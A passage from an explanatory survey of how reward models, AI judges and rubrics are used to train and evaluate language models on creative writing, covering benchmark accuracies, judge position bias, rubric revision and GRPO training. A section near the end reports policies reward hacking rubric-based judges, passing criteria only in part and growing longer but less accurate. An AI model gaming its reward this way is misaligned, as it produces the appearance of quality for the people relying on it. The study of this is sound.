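| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The experts were asked which caption was funnier, not which one the public preferred, so their 78% measures how often their own taste matched the crowd's. The fine-tuned model predicted the crowd's choices about as well as the experts matched them. But the study doesn't show how often the model and the experts agreed, and a model could score 82% by learning popular preferences that cartoonists dislike.

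Some evidence suggests that expert and crowd taste differ. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), an expert caption writer made no mistakes on two tasks built from the contest's finalists, but agreed with the crowd on only 60% of pairs in the easier voting test and 40% in the harder one. The paper attributes this gap to experts valuing originality and craft, while captions need to be widely accessible to win votes. The size of the gap is uncertain, because this is one person's result and Zhou and colleagues' experts averaged much higher, at 78%.

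Similarly, the reward model trained on writers' edits was right on 67% to almost 100% of pairs in the four expert datasets but only 51.0% in LM Arena, which is no better than guessing. LM Arena's labels come from website users choosing between two chatbots' answers. They are probably noisier too, since no system tested matched more than 60% of them.

Accuracy in the caption study also depended on choosing easy pairs. When the captions were closer in rank, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell 19 points and the average expert's fell 16. LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench also leave out close pairs. Such pairs are common during policy training, so a reward model will usually be less accurate there than on any of these tests.

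### A test labelled mostly by AI

*StoryAlign* introduces StoryRMB, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the best of four stories. Most of the candidates came from four language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 250 prompts also had a human-written story. Four other AI models ranked the candidates. If their rankings were similar enough, the majority verdict became the label after a human check. Human annotators ranked the stories themselves only when the AI models strongly disagreed. People asked to confirm a ranking may accept one they would not have produced, so these labels are weaker evidence of human taste than "human-verified" suggests.

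The best existing reward model, ArmoRM, matched the human choice 49.7% of the time, and several others scored below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o did best among the AI judges, at 66.3%. The researchers' own model, StoryReward-Qwen, reached 75.0%, while a version built on Llama reached only 61.4% with the same training data.

The Plackett–Luce model from the previous section makes these figures roughly comparable with those from the pairwise tests. If a reward model assigns equal strength to the three losing stories and *s* times that strength to the winner, its chance of picking the winner is *s*/(*s* + 3) among the four stories and *s*/(*s* + 1) in a pair. An accuracy of 66.3% then implies that *s* is about 5.9, which corresponds to 86% on pairs. StoryReward-Qwen's 75.0% corresponds to 90%.

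These results would be unusually high on any of the other tests. GPT-4o scored only 41% on the Writing Quality benchmark, and AI judges averaged 53.9% on WritingPreferenceBench. The most likely explanation is that StoryRMB's labels partly reflect AI models' preferences, which makes them easier for other AI models to predict. This would also help explain why the reward model trained on writers' edits scored just 24.0%, since it learned to mark down AI habits that AI judges often reward. Its training on short paragraphs probably matters less, since it did well on the much longer stories from *Art or Artifice?*.

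StoryReward's training data has a similar mixture of sources. Of about 100,000 pairs, some 6,000 compare human-written stories by how many readers they attracted on Douban, a Chinese website. Another 30,000 pair a human story with an AI rewrite that deliberately damages it, for example by spoiling the ending. In 10,000 more, AI models wrote both stories, but one model had seen how a human author continued the story. The researchers assumed that the human story was better than the damaged rewrite, and that the model that had seen the human continuation wrote the better story. They checked each assumption on 20 examples. In the remaining 54,000 or so pairs, more than half the total, an AI model chose between two AI stories.

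Existing reward models were less accurate when the winning story was human-written, which *StoryAlign* interprets as a bias towards AI writing. StoryReward did better on these sets, but the human story is always the correct answer in them, and StoryReward had been trained on 30,000 pairs in which the human version won. It may have learned to recognise human authorship, as the AI-text detector Pangram does, as well as to judge story quality.

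Some writing tests don't measure taste. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, removed requirements from a prompt one by one and assumed that each answer would be worse than the last. Their reward model's rankings correlated with this order at 0.946, and a prompted AI judge's at 0.936. Both figures measure how well a model detects ignored instructions, which is evidently much easier than judging style.

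### How reliable AI judges are without training

AI judges need no labels, so they would save developers a lot of money if their choices matched those of experts. The results so far are poor. On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o chose the AI text in 92.5% of pairs, although the label favoured the human text every time. Five examples in the prompt raised its average on the Writing Quality benchmark from 40.9% to 54.3%, but more examples didn't raise it further. Telling a judge to imitate a particular kind of reader doesn't help much. Zhou and colleagues tried nine personas, including Bob Mankoff, and the best result for GPT-4o was 76.5%, three points above its score with no persona.

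Newer models are not clearly better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested eight judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the texts in reverse order the second time. The table shows five of the judges.

| AI judge | Accuracy | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% |
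| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% |

A judge that changes its verdict with the order has picked the same position twice, so it is right once and wrong once. If *f* is the share of such pairs and *a* is the accuracy on the rest, then

overall accuracy = *f*/2 + (1 − *f*)*a*.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a fairly good judge of the 100 or so pairs on which its verdicts are consistent, matching the annotators' choices 72% of the time (*a* = 72%). Its overall score is low because its verdicts on the other pairs are inconsistent. Kimi-K2.6 is consistent, but its consistent verdicts match the annotators' only 57% of the time. Developers can improve a judge like DeepSeek-V4-Flash by asking it about each pair twice and discarding the pairs on which its verdict changes, but this does little for a judge whose consistent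 verdicts differ from the annotators'.

On this task, written criteria raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57.2% but didn't help the other judges, whose scores stayed the same or fell slightly. Models released later in 2026 may do better, although GPT-5.2's weak results suggest that general ability doesn't automatically bring better literary judgement.

### Why generative reward models win on one test and not another

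*Beyond Correctness* concludes that reward models should reason before they judge, because a generative reward model reached 81.8% accuracy while conventional scalar-head models averaged 52.7%. But on LitBench, a scalar model and a generative model that named only the winner both reached 78%, and training a generative model to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Part of the conflict comes from how *Beyond Correctness* presents its results. The 81.8% is the best generative model's best score, and it is for English only. Across the three generative models and two languages tested, the average is 65%. That is still 12 points above the scalar models' average, but the headline gap is 29 points. The scalar average is also slightly unreliable, because the published English results for two of the scalar models are identical in seven of the eight genres, probably through a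 copying error.

The three generative models' scores also differ widely. Two are 7-billion-parameter models from the RM-R1 family, but one scored 81.8% in English and the other 56.8%. Both write out their reasoning, so the 25-point difference must come from something else, such as the language models they were built on. Among the AI judges in the same study, models designed to reason did no better than the rest.

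The two studies also measure different things. Fein and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same Reddit pairs and tested them on similar pairs, so the designs can be compared fairly. *Beyond Correctness* tested existing models that other developers had trained on other data, including a scalar model meant for mathematics. Its result shows which of these models best judges unfamiliar creative texts. A generative model could well have an advantage there, because it can apply general knowledge about writing to a genre that its training labels didn't cover. A scalar model trained on 43,827 relevant pairs needs that knowledge less, because it can learn directly which stories people prefer.

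How people produced the labels probably matters too. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench applied written standards for creativity and style, and a model that writes an assessment may follow a similar procedure. Reddit voters had no rubric and may like a story for a joke in the last line or a topic in the news, which a careful written assessment is less likely to capture.

Finally, reasoning helps only if it is good. The LitBench model learned to reason by imitating GPT-4.1 and reached 72% accuracy, close to GPT-4.1's own 70.2% and well below what a model could achieve by training on the labels alone. Similarly, in the caption study, adding GPT-4o's explanations of the jokes reduced accuracy from 73% to 71%, while better explanations from o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, raised it to 76%.

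Other results suggest that reasoning helps modestly when combined with suitable labels. *UniCreative* reports 80.7% for its generative model, compared with about 78% for the best scalar models. The comparison figures match those for LitBench, so this is presumably the same test. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 57.6% when it learned only which text was better. It reached 67.3% when it also learned to write explanations, using ones that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written following examples by two professional writers. It did slightly better, at 70.2%, when it read the explanations during training but didn't write any. The much smaller ModernBERT-Large, trained without explanations, beat all of these versions.

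The evidence therefore doesn't show that generative reward models generally judge creative work better than scalar ones. A scalar model is a reasonable choice for developers with thousands of labels for the kind of writing they care about, and a generative one looks more promising when labels are few or genres vary. A decisive experiment would train both designs from the same language model on the same expert rankings, then test them on genres inside and outside the training data.

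### Choosing the best of several drafts

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes several drafts and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. It is also a more practical test of the reward model than accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, because people can compare the selected drafts with the others.

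*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* is the only one of these studies to run this test with professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, trained on the writers' edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the researchers discarded any that the reward model scored below the original. Each draft was then put in a set with a random revision from those kept and the highest-scoring revision. Nine writers recruited through leading American master's programmes ranked the texts within these sets, with three writers ranking each set.

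Writers gave the highest-scoring revision an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the first draft. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing well among the revisions rather than from revising itself. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time, or 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point. This is respectable, given that two experts in the study of fifty authors agreed on only about 70% of pairs, and those pairs set human prose against AI prose, which should be easier to tell apart than revisions of one draft.

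An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. A Bradley–Terry model would predict at least 95% for a gap of three points. The scores come from a 1-to-10 quality scale, so they were not meant as Bradley–Terry scores, and a developer who used them that way would greatly overestimate how sure the experts were.

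Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with lay readers. For each of 40 prompts, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories, and crowd workers compared the stories that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. They chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41%. This difference looks small for stories at opposite ends of a ranking, and the gain over an average story would presumably be smaller. But even a perfect model might not do much better. If these readers agreed only as often as the lay readers in the fifty-author study, the highest achievable rate would be between 54% and 64%.

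A judge's benchmark score may not carry over to other kinds of text. In the same experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the new AI-written stories, although it had matched Reddit's votes on 73% of human-written pairs.

*StoryAlign* used 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Two annotators ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The annotators ranked the story StoryReward chose below the one a rival reward model chose in fewer than 30% of cases. This test is better evidence of human taste than StoryRMB because people made the rankings themselves. But it compares reward models only with one another, so it doesn't show how much better their choices were than a story picked at random.

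Even a perfect reward model can only select the best draft in the batch. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* acknowledges that its improved texts are still far below the standard of expert writing. Its reward model's training data also contained very little writing of that standard, since it consisted of AI paragraphs and edited versions of them. For a later analysis, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, which they gave the maximum score of 10, and 80 by published master's students, which they gave 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while the medians for language models working from short prompts ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. Because the researchers chose the scores for the added paragraphs, this gap partly reflects their own view of how far AI writing falls short of expert writing.

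## Rubrics that put expert judgement into words

A reward model has to infer what experts value from their choices. The alternative is to ask the experts, or study their work, and write their standards down as a rubric. An AI judge then grades each answer on every criterion, and a program combines the grades. If criterion *k* has weight *w*_k and the answer earns grade *s*_k on it, then

score = Σ *w*_k *s*_k / Σ *w*_k.

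Developers can train a policy on this score without fitting a reward model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), from Scale AI, presents the method as a middle ground between checking answers for correctness and collecting preference rankings. Scale AI reports that a model trained this way scored 0.319 on a medical benchmark, compared with 0.249 for one trained on a single overall rating.

Rubrics can also make AI judges more accurate. RAND, an American research institute, found that a rubric cut AI graders' errors by 9 to 25 percentage points on open-ended benchmarks, including one of argumentative essays. But written criteria barely helped the AI judges that Chen and colleagues tested on creative texts. Essays may suit rubrics better because teachers already mark them against stated criteria.

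### A rubric for the library-book stories

Suppose that the novelist, the teacher and the editor agree on four criteria, and an AI judge grades each story from 0 to 10:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The form adds something that a plain telling would lack | 0.3 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| The ending is surprising but prepared for | 0.3 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| The reader can follow what happens | 0.2 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
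| The prose is precise, with nothing wasted | 0.2 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| **Score** | | **6.7** | **7.9** | **4.2** | **5.5** |

The scores rank the stories B, A, D, C, as the novelist and the majority did. Unlike a reward model's score, they come with reasons, so a developer can see that Story D lost most of its marks for its ending and for being hard to follow.

The weights are harder to get right than the criteria. Moving 0.2 of the weight from form to clarity would put Story A first, as the editor prefers, but it would also lift C above D, even though all three experts ranked C last. Adding up the grades also lets clear prose make up for a lack of ideas. Kim and Runco's formula avoids this by multiplying them, and a rubric can have a similar effect by capping the total of any story that fails an essential criterion.

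To save time, a developer might ask an AI model to write the rubric from the prompt alone. The model would probably produce a checklist: the man returns the book, the story conveys the forty years, the librarian responds, and the ending settles the fine. Story C meets every requirement, but Story B, in which the man never appears, could fail most of them.

### AI judges against the experts' originals

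*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found this problem in academic writing. The researchers removed one section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from a published computer science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges saw each pair in both orders. Without a rubric, they preferred the AI version to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

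Rubrics made matters worse. The researchers had GPT-5.6 write general instructions for generating a rubric for each missing section, and the AI version scored higher under the resulting rubrics every time. Early rubrics of this kind listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. This rewarded models for summarising the whole paper in every section and penalised the human authors for details they had left out on purpose.

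These results count against the judges only if the originals are better. Li and colleagues assume that they are, and report no test in which human readers compared the originals with the replacements. To choose papers for revising the rubrics, they had an AI model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, rate the writing in 400 papers, and they kept the top 13. That is an odd method for a study of how badly AI models recognise expert writing. The choice of fiction is easier to defend, because the novels used to revise the fiction rubrics were by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners.

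### Revising the rubrics

Meta's method, Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics, revises the instructions for writing rubrics and leaves the judge alone:

1. A model follows the current instructions to write a rubric for each missing section, using the rest of the paper.
2. An AI judge scores the original and the replacement against it.
3. Another model, the optimizer, reads the scores and the judge's brief reasons, starting with the cases where the original did worst. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in the original's favour.
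4. After several rounds, the researchers keep the best version.

The optimizer has no access to the texts, and the researchers instructed it to widen the gap through real quality rather than superficial signs of human authorship. In the first trial, it worked from eight papers over seven rounds, and the researchers checked the results on five others. On those five, the originals initially averaged 3.4 and the AI-written replacements 7.6. The originals moved ahead in the fourth round, and the averages eventually reached 5.0 and 2.7. Most of the change came from lower scores for the replacements.

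The revised instructions give 35% to 40% of the weight to whether a section keeps to its proper role. A single misplaced detail caps the score on that criterion at 5 out of 10, while a section loses no points for leaving out material that belongs elsewhere. This corrects the original fault but produces some blunt rules. For example, an abstract should report broad gains but not exact results. The abstract of *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models for fiction and health advice, gives three exact percentages, which many readers would find useful.

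Some evidence suggests that the revised rubrics measure more than whether a human wrote the paper. Well-written human papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's versions, average ones 0.95 higher and poor ones 0.37 higher. However, Muse Spark 1.1 also seems to have produced the ratings that sorted the papers into these groups.

### What training on the revised rubrics gained

Li and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized model from Alibaba, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. For paper sections, they trained it on one set of rubrics, created a second set aimed at its remaining faults, and trained it again on both. They kept a third set for testing. GPT-5.6 graded the tests on a scale where the human original scores 10.

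| Test | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections, first rubrics (used in training) | 8.1 | 11.3 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Paper sections, second rubrics (used in training) | 10.4 | 10.4 | 11.5 (GPT-5.6) |
| Paper sections, third rubrics (not used in training) | 8.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
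| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

Li and colleagues rank each model by its lowest score across the three sets of paper rubrics, which puts their model narrowly first. Their model tied with Claude Opus 5.5 on the third set, which is the fairest test. That is still a good result for a model of its size.

The second set of rubrics is less convincing. The rubrics were revised so that the human originals would score highest, but eight of the ten AI models tested scored above the originals on this set, including Qwen3.5-27B before any training. The set targeted the faults of one model after its first round of training, and may measure little else. By this set's standard, the first round did make that model worse, lowering its score from 10.4 to 7.0, while its score on the first set rose to 11.0.

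The largest gain was in fiction, where models read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote the next 300. But for this task, the researchers used the same kind of rubric in training and testing and changed only the judge. On Wikipedia sections, the model remained far behind most of the others. Li and colleagues partly blame the judge used in training, which may have been too weak to tell good encyclopedia writing from bad.

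### The claim to have solved AI slop

Jason Weston, one of the paper's senior authors, announced the work in September with the words "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". "Slop" is a common name for fluent but poor AI writing. Novaknown objected in *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) that the human evidence consisted of 38 judgements, 18 of them by authors rating sections of their own papers.

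The paper published in October confirms this count and adds that its authors also made the other 20 judgements. Without knowing which model had written which text, they preferred the trained model's paper sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. Random choices would produce 16 or more wins out of 18 less than once in a thousand attempts, so these judges almost certainly preferred the trained model's writing.

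But they had also designed the training, and they probably agree with its standard of good writing. Nothing in the study suggests that they are experts on fiction, though they are experts on their own papers. More importantly, they compared the trained model only with its untrained version. Showing that the problem is solved would require outside experts to compare the model's writing with the human originals and with the best other models, and to find it about as good as the originals. The paper is more cautious than the announcement. It describes the human tests as small and preliminary, and acknowledges that the rubrics may favour Meta's model and don't fully capture expert quality.

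### Checks written in code

The AI judge also failed to penalize some changes that are easy to measure. In a small experiment on stories, Li and colleagues multiplied the rubric score by the average of twelve marks, each for one feature of the text, such as sentence length, punctuation or the share of dialogue. A mark is highest when the feature is within one standard deviation of its value in the human passage, then falls steadily to a minimum at four standard deviations.

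| | Human original | Before training | Trained on rubric only | Trained on rubric and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Average of the twelve marks | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubric alone doubled the length of the model's sentences. Adding the code-based checks reversed most of that increase without lowering the rubric score. Vocabulary variety fell slightly with or without the checks.

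The checks reward resemblance to one human passage, which makes sense when a model has to continue someone else's novel. They would suit the library-book prompt less well. If the reference were a conventional story, Story B would lose marks for its short sentences and lack of dialogue, even though both are normal in overdue notices.

### Concepts that models can't pass on in words

A rubric can work only if words convey what the expert meant to the model that does the grading. Spangher and colleagues tested this for about 1,200 concepts in eight fields, including humour and storytelling. For each concept, the test runs as follows:

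1. One model receives a description of the concept, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and labels a set of texts as having it or not.
2. A second model sees the texts and labels but not the description, and writes its own description of the rule behind them.
3. The first model labels new texts twice, once with each description.
4. The researchers measure how closely the two sets of labels match, using mutual information.

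Mutual information is the number of bits that one set of labels provides about the other. If half the texts have the concept, identical labels give 1 bit, 90% agreement gives about 0.53, and unrelated labels give 0. In one check on 55 criteria, the average was only 0.052 bits, equivalent to about 63% agreement on evenly split labels, so some information was kept but much was evidently lost.

Spangher and colleagues improved the descriptions with a search algorithm, repeated the test with models of different sizes, and projected the results to models of unlimited ability. The concepts fell into three groups:

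- Models can already pass on concepts that depend on a short stretch of text, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise or how its set-up leads to its punchline.
- Stronger models may be able to pass on concepts that depend on the structure of a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent.
- Concepts tied to identity and awareness of social groups, such as comic voice, will probably remain out of reach. Adding examples to the description did little to help.

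The projections could be wrong, since they assume that current trends continue. A good match also shows only that the first model applied some rule that can be put into words. If the first model had labelled jokes as surprising whenever they were long, the second model could have inferred that rule, and the concept would have passed.

People agreed moderately or well on 76% of the concepts that models struggled with, so the difficulty with most of these concepts comes from the models rather than from vague language. This suggests that an AI judge using a rubric for jokes could grade the surprise in the last line, but its grades for "has a distinctive comic voice" may have little to do with what comedians mean by it. Experts could still express their view of comic voice by ranking jokes, but the study doesn't show whether a reward model would learn it from those rankings.

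### How a policy exploits a rubric

Even a rubric with clear criteria can fail once a policy trains against it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own pass-or-fail rubric. They used a weak AI judge in some runs and a strong one in others, and had three more capable models check the grades.

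When the policy was trained with the weak judge, its score from that judge rose steeply, but its score from the three checkers soon levelled off. Among criteria the policy had only just begun to pass, the share that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% without rising.

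Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer didn't say, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. The library-book rubric risks the first mistake by requiring an ending to be both surprising and prepared for. A judge might give high marks to a surprising ending that the story hasn't prepared for, so it would be safer to grade the two qualities separately.

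A stronger judge can't make up for a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge in training, AI judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but those asked about overall quality without a rubric preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something, which favoured longer answers.

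These results don't come from creative writing, and AI models made all the judgements, so they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in fiction. But Motwani and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small model to write stories scored with a fixed rubric. Its rubric score rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve.

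Their remedy combines rubrics with comparisons. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward is the share of the other stories that it beats. Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion has half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so the policy can't settle into exploiting any one of them. Human judges preferred the resulting stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. On one fiction benchmark, an AI judge preferred the method's stories to the untrained model's in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for ordinary rubric training. On another, the two methods scored almost the same.

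### Choosing between a rubric and a ranking

A rubric works better than a reward model when experts can say what they want and an AI judge can recognise it. Examples include the length and subject of a story, whether its plot makes sense, and whether an abstract sticks to summarising the paper. A rubric also suits projects with little expert time, because three novelists could produce a usable one in a day's discussion but far too few comparisons to train a reward model. Rubrics are also easy to correct. If the policy begins to fill its stories with similes, the developers can add a criterion the same day, whereas a reward model would need new labels.

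Rankings are better than rubrics for qualities that experts recognise but can't explain to a model, and for qualities that depend on one another. The overdue notices in Story B work because the clerk becomes more personal as the years pass, and separate grades for form and character might not reflect that connection. An expert who ranks whole stories can also penalise a fault that nobody thought to include in a rubric.

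Developers could use a rubric to reject stories that fail basic requirements and a reward model trained on expert rankings to choose among the rest. They should test the rubric as they would a reward model, by checking how often its scores agree with experts on pairs of AI-written answers. If the rubric does as well as the reward model, it is the better choice because people can read what it rewards. None of the studies described here trains one policy on a rubric and another on a reward model fitted to expert rankings of the same creative work, so how the two compare in training is unknown.

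## How a model is trained on a creative reward, and what it gains

Developers train the policy in much the same way whether a story's score comes from a reward model or a rubric. The five systems described here all use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. GRPO has the policy answer the same prompt several times, then makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so.

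### GRPO step by step

Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a piano that nobody in the house can play. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of stories, often between 6 and 16. They differ because it chooses words partly at random.
2. A reward model or AI judge gives each story a reward, *R*.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. The result is the story's advantage: *A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation.
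4. The program adjusts the policy so that the words of stories with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of stories with a negative advantage less probable.
5. It penalises the policy for drifting too far from the starting model, because otherwise the policy could abandon fluent English for any text that happened to score well.

If *ρ* is a word's new probability divided by its old one, the program tries to maximise the following quantity, averaged over all the words and stories:

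min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β × drift.

The "clip" keeps *ρ* within a distance ε of 1. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a word in a good story by more than 20% brings no extra benefit, so one lucky story can't change the policy too much. The number β sets the weight of the drift penalty.

GRPO compares the policy's stories only with one another, so if all the piano stories are dull, the least dull one still gets a positive advantage. Every word in a story also gets the same advantage, so if a brilliant last line earns the story a high reward, training reinforces the clumsy opening too. And because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, four stories with rewards of 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03 get the same advantages as four with rewards of 1, 3, 5 and 7, even if the differences in the first group are just noise.

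### Turning comparisons into rewards

When a reward model only picks the better of two stories, developers can turn its choices into rewards with a round-robin. The model compares every story in the group with every other, and each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to write long texts, uses this method as a baseline, and Motwani and colleagues use it in their rubric training.

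If the judge puts four stories in a consistent order, the rewards are:

| Story | Wins | Win rate | Win rate minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.50 | +1.34 |
| Second | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| Third | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Worst | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

The win rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373, so the best story's advantage is 0.5/0.373, or 1.34.

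These four advantages are the same for any consistent order, whether the worst story is terrible or almost as good as the best. Separate scores preserve the size of the differences. The scores given earlier to the library-book stories (1.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −2.0) would produce advantages of +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52, which reflect how much worse the last story was than the others. A round-robin, however, can handle circular preferences. If story A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, then A, B and C each get +0.58 and D gets −1.73.

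The main drawback is the cost, since a group of 16 stories requires 120 comparisons.

### Comparing with one reference

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these comparisons. The method, developed at Alibaba, picks one of the policy's 16 answers at random and compares the others with it. An answer gets +1 if it beats this reference and −1 if it doesn't. The method uses these scores directly as the advantages.

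A single round can be unfair. If the reference happens to be the second-best of four stories, the third gets the same −1 as the worst. But the unfairness averages out. A story with win rate *w* beats a random reference with probability *w*, so its average reward is

*w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1.

For the four stories in the table, that gives +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1, which are proportional to the round-robin advantages. The method therefore gives a noisier version of the same signal with about an eighth as many comparisons.

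Jia and colleagues also discard groups in which nearly all the answers beat the reference or nearly all lose to it. This protects the policy from an unusually good or bad reference, but with a consistent judge it also removes every group whose reference is one of the three best answers. In the groups that remain, the three best answers always get the same +1, so the policy gets no extra reward for writing an exceptional story instead of a good one. Real judges are inconsistent, which weakens this effect.

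*Rewarding Creativity* uses the same conversion. *UniCreative* instead picks a separate random opponent for each answer and gives +2 for a win and −2 for a loss. It also subtracts 5 if the policy writes a long text without an outline or a short text with one, and up to 5 more for the wrong length. A long story that wins without an outline therefore scores −3, lower than the −2 for one that loses with an outline. These penalties can outweigh quality early in training, but once every answer in a group has the right format, quality alone determines which answers score higher.

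Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, use a published human story as the reference, but don't compare it with the policy's stories in pairs. An AI judge scores the human story and the policy's five attempts against the same rubric. The human story's advantage is

*A* = α × (human score − mean of the five) / standard deviation of the five,

where α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the human story scores four standard deviations above the policy's average, its advantage is 1.6, and the policy becomes more likely to write those exact words. This adds imitation to reinforcement learning. The pull weakens as the policy's scores approach the human's, and it would reverse if they overtook it.

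### Who judged the results

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed the fifth system, RLMR, at the Chinese company Tencent. It combines a reward model for writing with a check on whether the answer meets the prompt's explicit requirements. The table shows how each system did against a closely related model in its main test.

| Study | Source of the preference labels | Parameters (billions) | Judges of the final texts | Baseline | Result |
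|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | People of unstated expertise, 200,000 pairs | 8 to 72 | "Experts", number not given; 200 prompts | Same model trained on writing quality only | 45.5% wins |
| Jia and colleagues | Alibaba's own preference data, about 10,000 writing pairs | 32 | People, not described; 166 prompts | Same model before reinforcement learning | 28% wins, 64% ties, 8% losses |
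| *Rewarding Creativity* | Screenwriters and AI models | 72 | People, not described; 300 prompts | Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% wins, 10.1% ties, 17.5% losses |
| *UniCreative* | Reddit votes and labelled Chinese greetings | 1.7 to 8 | AI models only | Same model before reinforcement learning | Benchmark score up from 77.1 to 82.4 |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | None; an AI judge applies a rubric | 9 | Two freelancers; 20 prompts | Untrained model | 57.5% wins, 20% ties, 22.5% losses |

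Only Rajendhran and colleagues describe their human judges in any detail. They hired two native English speakers through Upwork, both with experience of copyediting or freelance writing. The judges were therefore independent of the research team, but closer to quasi-experts than to established novelists. They scored each text separately, without knowing which model had written it, and the researchers derived the wins from the scores. With ties counted as half a win, the trained model won 67.5% of the time (95% confidence interval: 55% to 80%). Against an untrained model three times its size, it won 51.2% of the time, effectively a draw.

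Liao and colleagues report a 72.75% win rate "in manual expert pairwise evaluations", but in their detailed results RLMR wins 45.5% of comparisons with the model trained on writing quality alone and 33.5% with one trained on a simple average of the two rewards. The higher figure probably comes from the first comparison, where RLMR won 91 of 200. Adding half of the other 109 gives 145.5, which is exactly 72.75% of 200. That calculation is right only if all 109 were ties, so 45.5% is the safer figure. Neither comparison shows how the trained model compares with the original one or with another company's.

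*Rewarding Creativity* reports the largest gain over a starting model and the best result in human evaluation against a leading commercial model of its time. Its model's stories beat those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1% of comparisons and lost in 25.4%. But the task may have favoured its model, which had already been trained on about 5,000 examples in the same format, where each prompt supplied a story background, an outline and character profiles.

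Jia and colleagues' trained model did clearly better than the model they started from, with 47 wins and 13 losses. Against a version trained with a conventional scalar reward model, it had 28 wins, 18 losses and 120 ties. If those two trained models were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

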